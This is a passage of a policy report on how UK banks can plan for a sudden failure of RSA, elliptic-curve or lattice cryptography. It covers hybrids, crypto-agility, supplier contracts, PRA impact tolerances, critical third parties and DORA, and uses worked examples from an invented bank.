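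Estonia faced a similar problem in 2017. Researchers warned the government that attackers might be able to calculate the private keys in about 760,000 national identity cards, which people used to log in to their banks and sign contracts. The fault was in how the cards' chips generated RSA keys, not in RSA itself. The same chips could also make elliptic-curve signatures, so the government wrote an update that people could install from home. About two months after the warning, it suspended the certificates of cards that still had the old keys. Estonia had a spare method by luck. A bank can arrange one in advance, but it may have less than two months to switch.

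### The inventory and the ranking

The migration inventory records where the bank uses cryptography. Business Quarter notes that this includes third-party applications and connections to other firms. For an emergency, each entry also needs an owner whom colleagues can reach at night, a contact at the supplier, the names of the parties at the other end of the connection, and a note of whether the bank can disable the cryptographic method by changing a setting.

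Staff should be able to search the inventory by cryptographic method and, within minutes, list every system that accepts RSA signatures. They also need a copy they can open if the bank's own login system is down. The bank should guard all copies closely, because an attacker could use the inventory to find targets.

The bank then ranks its systems. The G7 Cyber Expert Group recommended a risk-based approach with critical systems first, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *G7 Cyber Expert Group releases roadmap for post-quantum cryptography transition* (2026). The bank ranks uses of encryption by how much harm disclosure would do and how many years the data must stay secret, and uses of signatures by what a forger could do before anyone noticed.

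A contingency plan should also account for how long each system would be out of action. Suppose a failed settlement gateway costs a bank £50 million a day, but the bank can switch it to another method in 2 days. A failure of its cash machines costs only £5 million a day, but engineers need 60 days to visit them all. The gateway failure would cost £100 million in total and the cash machine failure £300 million, so the bank may benefit more from preparing a fallback for the cash machines.

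### What makes a system agile

The NCSC argued in its 3 December post that the migration should include cryptographic agility. Agility depends mostly on how engineers write software.

In a rigid payment program, the instruction to sign with 2,048-bit RSA might appear in 300 places, and the database might reserve exactly 256 bytes for each signature. To switch to ML-DSA, programmers would have to find and edit all 300 instructions and enlarge the database to hold the much larger signatures. The NCSC warned in *Next steps in preparing for post-quantum cryptography* that the new methods "will not necessarily be drop-in replacements".

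In an agile program, the payment software signs payments by calling a shared library. Administrators choose the signing method in a central policy, and the database has room for signatures of different sizes. Barker and colleagues point out that the policy can also treat old and new data differently. For example, a bank could forbid staff to encrypt new data with an old cipher but still allow them to decrypt stored files.

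In agile communication, each message carries a label that identifies its cryptographic method, and the two computers agree on the best method that both support. In a downgrade attack, somebody in the middle alters this negotiation so that both sides settle on a weak method. Engineers therefore have to protect the negotiation and eventually remove old methods. Supporting more methods also takes more code, which leaves more places for bugs.

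Some evidence suggests that the effort pays off. TNO (2025), a report from the Dutch research organisation, says that after its programmers reworked a code base along these lines, adding new methods was "a piece of cake". TNO was describing its own work, though, and a bank's decades-old mainframe would be much harder to rework. The Record quotes the NCSC on critical infrastructure that depends on "legacy systems that are hard to upgrade".

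For such systems, Barker and colleagues suggest a gateway, a separate machine that sits in front of the old system and handles cryptography for it. The bank can then update the gateway without changing the old system, but traffic between the two still needs some other protection.

Hardware is the least flexible part because many chips cannot accept a new cryptographic method after leaving the factory. Barker and colleagues therefore advise designers to build in the most conservative version available. For a device that checks software updates against a permanent key, the hash-based SLH-DSA is a good candidate, because its large signatures matter little when updates are rare.

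*Building a Quantum-Safe Security Posture*, by the trade event organiser Infosecurity Europe, presents the payments industry as the NCSC's model for agility, and the industry's record partly supports this. EMVCo, which maintains the chip-card standards, reviews every year how long each size of RSA key should stay in use. But in 2016, eleven years after researchers announced the weakness in SHA-1, the card processor Worldpay had to ask for an exception to the ban on new SHA-1 certificates because more than 10,000 of its payment terminals could not handle the replacement.

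### Hybrid schemes

In a hybrid key agreement, a phone and a server run both an elliptic-curve exchange and an ML-KEM exchange. They hash the two resulting secrets together to produce the AES key, so an attacker who recovers only one secret cannot calculate the key.

If each method has a 5 per cent chance of failing over some period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent. The hybrid is therefore 20 times less likely to fail than either method alone. But if one failure makes the other more likely, much of that benefit disappears.

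| Chance that the second method fails if the first has | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.25% |
| 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

A single AI advance could contribute to more than one of these failures. Elliptic curves and lattices involve different mathematics and used to be studied largely by different specialists, but an AI company can set the same model to work on both. Anthropic published its lattice results on 30 November and within a week acknowledged separate weaknesses in methods already in use. A theorem can also have consequences in several fields, as when researchers used OpenAI's result about logical expressions to attack structured lattices.

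Nobody knows which row of the table is right, but 0.25 per cent is probably too optimistic. CIRG encourages hybrids whose parts have different mathematical foundations, which should help, but this does not protect against flaws in software the parts share. If both parts get their random numbers from the same faulty generator, an attacker may be able to predict both secrets.

An attacker who has recorded encrypted traffic can read it once both methods have failed, even if they fail years apart, so the bank has to consider how likely each is to fail at any point while the data is sensitive. With signatures, the bank can replace the first method to fail before the second one does.

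A hybrid signature helps only if the receiver requires both parts to be valid. During a migration, receivers may accept either part so that older systems keep working. A forger then needs to break only one method. If each method independently has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent, nearly twice the risk of using a single method.

Hybrids use little extra bandwidth, because an elliptic-curve key is tiny compared with an ML-KEM one. The larger drawback is complexity. Barker and colleagues note that with hybrid signatures, somebody has to certify two public keys, and the bank may need a second migration when it drops the older method. They add that some organisations will leave the older method in place where running it takes few resources.

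### Choosing a security level

CIRG also recommends that organisations adopting ML-KEM and ML-DSA choose the highest security level each application can support. Higher levels make the strongest known attacks, including Anthropic's, harder to carry out, and leave more margin if someone improves those attacks.

Moving a banking app from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 is relatively easy, because it adds only 864 bytes to each connection. Signatures on payment cards are harder to upgrade, because the largest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 4,627 bytes and a card chip has little memory. The bank may have to accept a lower security level on its cards and plan to replace them sooner.

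Higher security levels would help much less if somebody found a fast attack on the underlying mathematical problem. Larger RSA keys, which the NSA suggested as a stopgap, would also help much less against a quantum computer.

### Supplier contracts

A bank cannot switch off an encryption method in software that only its supplier can change, so part of its contingency plan has to be in its contract with that supplier.

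The bank's contract with a supplier could require the supplier to list the cryptographic components in its products, as Barker and colleagues suggest. It could also set a deadline for telling the bank about a weakness, and require the supplier to support a second cryptographic method and take part in rehearsals. The bank needs to know its place in the supplier's queue, because every customer will ask for help on the same day when a serious weakness is discovered.

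Cloud contracts need particular care because the bank and the provider share responsibility. The provider typically looks after the hardware and its own cryptographic services, while the bank looks after its applications and settings. If a bank runs its own encryption software on rented servers, it will have to replace that software itself.

Compensation under the supplier's contract may come a year after a failure, too late to keep payments running. For its most important services, the bank therefore needs a fallback that works without the supplier.

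### Running a reduced service

Before an emergency, the bank should decide which services it would keep, limit or stop. Manual checks can replace some cryptography, but they do not scale well.

For example, a bank that normally sends 2,000 payments above £250,000 each day might want staff to confirm each one by telephone while signatures are unreliable. At 12 minutes a payment, that would take 400 hours, or 58 people on seven-hour shifts. If 300 of the payments exceed £1 million, checking only those would take 60 hours, or 9 people. The bank would then have to accept more risk on the other 1,700, delay them, or temporarily lower its limits. Managers can make that choice much better in advance than during an emergency.

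The telephone numbers must come from records that an attacker could not have altered, because a number in a forged payment message would connect the bank to the forger.

### Who decides, and how the bank rehearses

NAESB, a North American energy standards body, circulated migration advice that suggests finding a senior sponsor, such as the chief technology officer, who can explain the work to the board. UK regulators also want boards to take responsibility for cyber risk. But a board may need a day to meet, so the plan should name an executive who can suspend a service immediately, and at least two deputies.

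The plan should also specify what evidence would justify that decision. The RSA rumour of late November had no published evidence behind it, and a bank that had switched off RSA that Saturday would have locked out its own customers. A sensible plan might have staff check the inventory and call the NCSC after a rumour, prepare the replacement after a credible expert warning, and switch after official confirmation or a forged signature on one of the bank's own systems.

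How likely an attack must be to justify suspending a service depends on the costs of suspension and of a real attack. If suspending the service for a day would cost £10 million and leaving it open to forgers during a real attack would cost £500 million, suspension is cheaper on average once the chance of an attack that day exceeds 2 per cent. The bank may therefore have to suspend the service even when it thinks the alarm is much more likely to be false than real.

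A bank can find out whether its contingency plan works by rehearsing it. Barker and colleagues describe four levels of maturity in cryptographic agility. At the lowest, each team chooses its own cryptography and nobody has an overall view. By the third, the organisation continually tests its ability to change cryptographic methods.

A bank could begin with a discussion exercise in which the organiser announces that an encryption method has failed and times how long staff take to list the affected systems. It could then practise switching methods on a test system, and later on a low-value live connection. Timing these exercises would let the bank base its plan on measurements instead of guesses. A bank that expects to restore service in 5 days may find that it needs 12, because one supplier has to approve every change.

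### Three failures at one bank

The table describes an invented retail bank partway through its migration.

| System | What keeps data secret | What proves identity | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online login | Hybrid of elliptic curves and ML-KEM, or elliptic curves alone on older phones | Signature from the bank's server | Telephone and branches |
| Payment authorisation | The login connection | Signature from the customer's phone | Codes from a card reader |
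| Messages to other banks | Elliptic curves alone | Signature from the sending bank | Shared symmetric keys |
| Archived customer records | AES-256 in storage, elliptic curves for copies sent to a second site | Signatures on contracts | Offline copy |

**Today's key agreement weakens.** If researchers find a practical attack on elliptic-curve key agreement that runs on ordinary computers, the bank can set its login servers to refuse any connection that does not include ML-KEM. Within hours, that protects most customers and the payments they authorise over the same connection. The bank must suspend app access for customers with older phones and send them to the telephone service or a branch.

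A bank cannot fix its links to other banks on its own. The banks could fall back on symmetric keys that couriers had delivered earlier. If each pair of 20 banks shares a separate key, they need 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 keys, which is manageable only if they prepare the keys in advance. A bank without these keys has to suspend the links or send only messages that would do little harm if somebody read them.

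The archive is still safe under AES, but the bank should stop sending copies to the second site until it has secured that connection. The bank cannot recover traffic that somebody has already copied, but it can limit the damage by replacing passwords and card numbers. It has to secure the connection first, or the new passwords would leak too. It cannot replace a customer's date of birth or medical history.

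**Today's signatures weaken.** If attackers can forge signatures, a fake server could impersonate the bank, although previously recorded traffic stays secret as long as key agreement holds. The bank needs a certificate that uses another signature method, and customers' phones must already hold the public key to check it. If the bank waits until after the break to send that key in a software update, an attacker may be able to forge the update.

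The bank can ask customers to confirm payments with a card reader, which produces codes from a symmetric key shared by the card and the bank. It may have to suspend large payments to new payees for customers who have no reader. Messages to other banks can carry authentication codes made with shared keys. These codes let the receiving bank check who sent a message, but they would not settle a dispute in court, because either bank could have produced them. The bank should also stop automatically accepting instructions for very large payments.

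The threat to the bank's archive is slower. Once an old signature method is broken, a forger could create a mortgage contract and date it 2019. Barker and colleagues note that organisations need a way to handle documents signed with a method they have to replace. One way is to hash the whole archive while the old signatures are still sound, and lodge the hash with an independent party. Anyone can later check whether a contract was in the archive on that date. The bank still cannot reverse a final settlement, or easily prove the age of a document it left out of the hashed archive.

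These two failures could happen together, because many banks use elliptic curves for both key agreement and signatures. Those banks would then need both sets of fallbacks at once.

**The new lattice standard weakens.** Finally, somebody might find an attack on ML-KEM that works on ordinary computers. The elliptic-curve half of the hybrid login connections would still protect them, so the bank would not need to suspend them. It would have to return any connection that relied on ML-KEM alone to a hybrid, or close it. The bank should also postpone any plans to use ML-DSA, which relies on similar lattices, and consider SLH-DSA for signatures.

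The bank would then need another post-quantum method for key agreement. One option is FrodoKEM, the unstructured design with much larger keys. Another is HQC, which uses error-correcting codes and which NIST chose in March 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM.

If ML-KEM were broken, attackers could read any recorded traffic that only ML-KEM had protected. Recordings of hybrid traffic would be about as safe as if the bank had never added ML-KEM, so a future quantum computer could decrypt them. This assumes that the elliptic-curve half still works, but nobody outside the small group that knows the details of the discovery announced on 2 December can be sure it does.

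### Doubt about lattices as a reason to wait

Although the new standards might fail, CIRG points out that waiting for something more certain would prolong reliance on older methods that a quantum computer could break far more easily. The withheld discoveries probably affect some of those methods too.

For key agreement, a hybrid of ML-KEM and the bank's existing method largely addresses doubts about ML-KEM's security. If ML-KEM fails completely, the bank still has the protection it would have had by waiting, apart from the risk of bugs in the extra software. Waiting would gain the bank little and would leave more traffic for attackers to record.

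The objection is stronger for equipment that the bank cannot update. If it installs 5,000 cash machines that can only ever use ML-DSA, and ML-DSA fails, it will have to replace them all. It should insist on machines that can accept another method, even if they arrive a year later. Otto reports that the NSA's advisory stressed ease of replacement as well as strength, because systems bought now may rely on the same cryptography for years.

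### The risks of a hurried change

Changing cryptography in a hurry can do more harm than the weakness itself. Ryan advised organisations already using the lattice standards to "do nothing" for now about Anthropic's results, because they were more likely to expose data through a mistake while rushing to change keys or methods. That was good advice because nobody could carry out the attack. If an attack were practical, leaving the old method in place would be more dangerous than changing it quickly.

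Banks have caused serious outages with changes they planned for years. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform over a weekend. Up to 1.9 million of them lost online access to their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. An independent review criticised the inadequate testing and the decision to move nearly all customers at once. TSB was replacing far more than its cryptography, but a bank that changed every login connection in one night would run a similar risk with less preparation.

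In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA within a week. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the outages, but that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's to patching flaws that AI had found. Patching software is different from adopting a new cryptographic method, but the NSA outage shows that urgent security work can interrupt even an organisation with a great deal of expertise.

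A bank can reduce the risk by moving a small group of customers first. If it has ten million customers and moves 1 per cent of them, a fault affects 100,000 people, and engineers can correct it before moving the rest. In an emergency, the bank might allow an hour for each stage instead of a week.

Keeping the old method ready in case the new one fails, as engineers normally do, is dangerous here. Switching back would reopen the weakness, and an attacker might disrupt the new method to make the bank do so. The plan should therefore specify who can approve a return to the old method, for which services and for how many hours. Some services, such as high-value payments, may be safer kept closed until the new method works.

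## What regulators can require of banks

Braddick's request for contingency plans had no legal force of its own. The PRA makes binding rules under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, normally after publishing a draft for comment. It cannot fine a bank merely for ignoring something the PRA's chief executive told MPs.

Under the Act, the PRA can follow up by ordering a bank to hand over information, making it pay for an independent expert's report, or imposing requirements on that bank alone. It can also make a rule without consulting anyone if the delay would harm firms' safety and soundness. The morning after the hearing, a supervisor could have required a bank to hand over its cryptographic inventory.

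The PRA can also punish failures that no specific rule describes. After TSB's botched IT migration in 2018, the PRA and the FCA fined the bank £48.65 million, partly for failing to manage the project and its outsourcing risks. The PRA later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. A bank whose payment service failed because it had not prepared for a broken signature method could face a similar case, and its directors would struggle to argue that they had no warning of the risk.

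### Important services and impact tolerances

Among binding rules, the PRA's rules on keeping services running come closest to requiring a cryptographic contingency plan. They apply to banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, and a parallel set applies to insurers.

A bank must first identify its important business services. A service counts if the bank provides it to somebody else and disrupting it could threaten the bank's safety and soundness or, for systemically important banks, the stability of the UK financial system. Sending customers' payments would normally qualify, while an internal function such as payroll would not. The bank must then document all the people, processes and technology that each important service needs, which should include its cryptography.

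The bank then sets an impact tolerance for each service, which is the longest disruption it can allow. The tolerance must include a length of time or a deadline, and the bank can add other measures, such as the value of delayed payments. It marks the point where disruption would first endanger the bank or the financial system, so the bank should aim to restore the service well before then.

Every bank must be able to stay within its tolerances during a "severe but plausible" disruption, and had until 31 March 2025 to meet this requirement. It must test this regularly and keep a written self-assessment. The PRA can ask to see the current self-assessment and every version from the previous three years. The board must approve the list of services, the tolerances and the self-assessment.

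In a supervisory statement on these rules, the PRA says it expects banks to set tolerances on the assumption that a disruption will happen, whatever its cause or probability. A bank therefore cannot give itself an extra week to restore payments after a cryptographic failure just because such failures are rare.

### A broken signature method and a 6pm deadline

Suppose a bank treats high-value payments as an important business service and sets its tolerance at the end of the working day, when CHAPS normally closes at 6pm. At 8am the NCSC confirms that attackers can forge the signatures on the bank's payment messages, and the bank stops sending the messages.

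The bank's fallback is to authenticate messages with symmetric keys it already shares with the other parties. Staff need 8 hours in all: 1 to list the affected systems, 3 to agree the change with the other parties, 2 to make it and 2 to test it.

| Preparation | Time needed | Payments resume | Compared with the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared keys in place and rehearsed | 8 hours | 4pm | 2 hours to spare |
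| The same, but a supplier takes 4 hours to approve the change | 12 hours | 8pm | 2 hours late |
| No shared keys | 5 days | 8am, five days later | 4 days and 14 hours late |

The supplier's delay would not excuse the bank in the second row, because the PRA expects firms to stay within tolerance whether or not they use third parties. Even the best-prepared bank would miss the deadline if the news came at noon. To meet it, the bank would have to make the change in 6 hours instead of 8, or have a quicker way to send its most urgent payments.

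A tolerance that also measured value could allow for a partial service. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication effective practices cyber response and recovery* (2025) reports that the regulators had seen the most mature firms consider value and volume as well as time. If the 300 largest payments made up 90 per cent of the value, nine people could confirm them by telephone and get most of the money moving that day, while smaller payments waited.

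A bank should not reopen too soon just to meet the deadline. The PRA accepts in its statement that continuing a service may do more harm than suspending it when a firm cannot be sure its data is sound, and that a tolerance should not force a firm into inappropriate action. A bank that resumed payments at 5.55pm with signatures it could not trust would meet its tolerance but might send millions of pounds to a forger.

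If the broken method also protected CHAPS, the central payment system, every bank would have to wait for the Bank of England to accept a fallback. The Bank runs CHAPS, so it can set technical conditions for taking part. It could require post-quantum signatures, which would give banks a common deadline without a new PRA rule.

### Gaps in the resilience rules

Banks and supervisors could disagree about whether a cryptographic failure is "plausible". Before the autumn of 2026, a bank might reasonably have left a sudden mathematical break out of its tests. That omission is much harder to defend now that the NCSC has confirmed a discovery about algorithms in use.

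No bank could keep all its services going if every common public-key method failed on the same day. In its statement, the PRA also accepts that rapid technological change may be a reason for missing a tolerance, because improvements take time. A reasonable compromise would be for banks to test the failure of one method at a time. If a test showed that a bank could not stay within its tolerance, the PRA would expect a plan with dates for fixing the problem.

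The rules are weaker on secrecy because they measure disruption. An attacker could decrypt ten years of recorded traffic without delaying any payments, so a bank could stay within every tolerance while its customers' records leaked. Data protection law requires appropriate security for personal data, but it does not cover some of what a bank needs to keep secret, such as certain messages to its supervisors.

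The resilience rules also do not specify a cryptographic method or a date for replacing one. That would be an advantage if ML-KEM failed, since no PRA rule would require banks to use it. But it does not reduce each bank's temptation to let others migrate first.

### Cloud and technology suppliers

Until recently, UK financial regulators could influence most technology suppliers only through the banks that used them. Regulators can now oversee some suppliers directly as critical third parties. The FCA's *Critical third parties* defines these as providers whose disruption or failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it.

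The Treasury decides which suppliers qualify, using a power in section 312L of the 2000 Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no suppliers for the first 18 months because, as MoFo's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains, they apply to a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it.

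The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle companies. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Bottomline and Form3 are particularly relevant here because they provide payment technology to banks.

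Form3 told Wraight that it runs its services across several cloud providers at once. This protects well against one provider's data centre failing, but it would not help if all the providers relied on the same broken signature method.

Designated suppliers must identify and manage risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and client firms, according to FindKnowDo's *UK Regulators to Begin Overseeing Systemically Important Vendors*. In a cryptographic emergency, a bank would urgently need to learn from its cloud provider which of its services used the weak method and when the provider would replace it. While the regulators were drafting the rules, firms asked for more information sharing and providers wanted to limit their costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

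The regulators can direct a designated supplier to act, censure it publicly or restrict the services it provides to financial firms, but they cannot fine it. Restricting a large cloud provider would hurt its banking customers almost as much as the provider, so regulators would be reluctant to do it. Their powers to obtain information and give directions are probably more useful.

The regime also leaves out much of what a bank depends on. Regulators oversee only the systemic services that designated suppliers provide to finance, so Google Cloud's designation does not cover Chrome or Android. Four of the eight technology companies that backed the US guidance on 2 December belong to groups with a designated company. The other four are Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare and OpenAI. The Treasury can designate more suppliers, but expects the number to stay small.

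### Which documents bind

The UK regulators are consulting until 26 February 2027 on the draft cyber guidance they published on 19 November. Since the guidance adds no new rules, a bank has no reason to wait for the final version before starting its cryptographic plan.

The AI practices the regulators released the same day carry even less weight because, as Financial News reported, they are not part of the regulators' formal expectations. The Bank's news release that day also announced effective practices on quantum risk. A supervisor can use such documents to ask a bank good questions, but the PRA could not penalise a bank simply for taking a different approach.

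| Document | Does it bind banks? |
|---|---|
| PRA operational resilience rules | Yes, in full since 31 March 2025 |
| PRA supervisory statement on those rules | No, but it sets out what supervisors expect |
| Rules for critical third parties | No, they bind designated suppliers |
| Draft cyber guidance of 19 November | No, and the final version will explain existing duties |
| AI practices of 19 November | No |
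| NCSC migration timetable | No |
| Braddick's evidence to MPs | No |

Banks will have more binding duties from 18 March 2027, when new rules on reporting incidents and suppliers take effect. Araullo reported in *UK regulators tighten cyber rules as third-party breaches surge* that the rules will give firms less time to report incidents and increase scrutiny of their supply chains. More than 40 per cent of the cyber incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party. Better records of banks' suppliers should also help regulators identify which supplier could delay many banks' migration.

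Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, said of cyber resilience in November that "our response shouldn't always be more rules", and that firms had asked for clarity about good practice. His argument is reasonable for firms that want to prepare but do not know how, but less convincing for a bank that knows what to do and keeps postponing it because nobody has set a deadline.

### Doubts about supervisors' tools

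In a speech in London on 3 December, Martin Moloney of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) questioned the value of extra capital and doubted that supervisors had the tools they needed. He said it was "not obvious or clear how we get to where we need to" in protecting banks against rapid advances in hacking and decryption. Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, called his remarks some of the bluntest yet by a financial watchdog on the subject.

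Moloney expected national cyber security centres to play an important part, but said governments treat risks such as quantum decryption as a national security matter and may disagree about what to do. The FSB's members include authorities from the United States, China and Russia. A government that knew which algorithm was weak would have little reason to tell the FSB, since its rivals could use the information to attack systems that still used it.

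The same difficulty exists within one country. A bank supervisor who has not seen the details of the withheld discovery cannot judge whether a bank is replacing the right systems first.

But supervisors can test a bank's ability to change methods without knowing any secrets. For example, the PRA could tell 20 banks at 9am that an imaginary attack had broken a named signature method, and ask each for a list of affected systems by noon. It could then send its specialists to the banks that failed to produce one. Moloney is right that international coordination will be hard, but a national regulator can run such a test on its own.

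Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, took the simpler step of surveying firms, and found that some had no plans for quantum-safe encryption. Reuters didn't report how many firms FINMA surveyed or what share had no plans, so its story doesn't show how common the problem is. A UK survey that published those figures would give the Systemic Resilience Council a much better starting point.

### Duties on banks elsewhere

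The European Union has gone further than the UK by writing cryptography into binding rules for financial firms. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. A technical standard under DORA, which the European Commission adopted in 2024, requires a bank to have a written encryption policy that provides for changing its methods when advances in code-breaking make that necessary. A bank that cannot change a method must find other ways to reduce and monitor the risk. It must also keep a register of the certificates used in systems that support its critical or important functions.

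These duties come close to what Braddick asked for, although the standard sets no date for post-quantum migration. A UK banking group with a bank in Dublin or Frankfurt should already have such a policy there and could adapt it for London at little cost.

DORA has its own regime for critical technology suppliers, which made its first designations in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*. If a designated supplier refuses to provide information or accept an inspection, its EU overseer can charge it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, that would be about €2.7 million a day, which is a more credible threat than cutting off its banking customers.

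Singapore has relied on advice. In February 2024 its central bank, which also supervises banks, advised financial firms to keep an inventory of their cryptography and make it easier to replace. It did not set a deadline for migration.

### The call for urgent regulation

On 4 December, the chair of the Commons technology committee called for urgent regulation in response to warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption, Politics Home reported. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had already called for an AI safety law and an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

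The day before the chair spoke, the Prime Minister's spokesperson said that "the government is already acting" and pointed to the NCSC's timetable for migration. The NCSC had been giving advice for years, but banks do not have to follow the timetable, so the government's statement does not rebut the argument for binding rules.

The PRA could already propose a rule, without a new Act of Parliament, requiring the largest banks to migrate their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2031. A common date would help banks put pressure on suppliers and on each other. But it could also encourage them to install ML-KEM quickly, in ways that are hard to change later, and it would be harsh on a small bank whose only supplier was late.

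UK financial regulators have little authority over AI developers, but a new UK law could require developers to report serious cryptographic weaknesses directly to the NCSC. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their discoveries to the US government, and the NCSC learned of them from its American partner. However, each additional report would create another copy of a dangerous secret, and the law would be hard to enforce against a laboratory with no business in the UK.

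Any such law would take months to pass. In the meantime, the PRA could use its existing powers to ask every large bank to include the failure of one cryptographic method in its next round of scenario tests and to record the result in its self-assessment.
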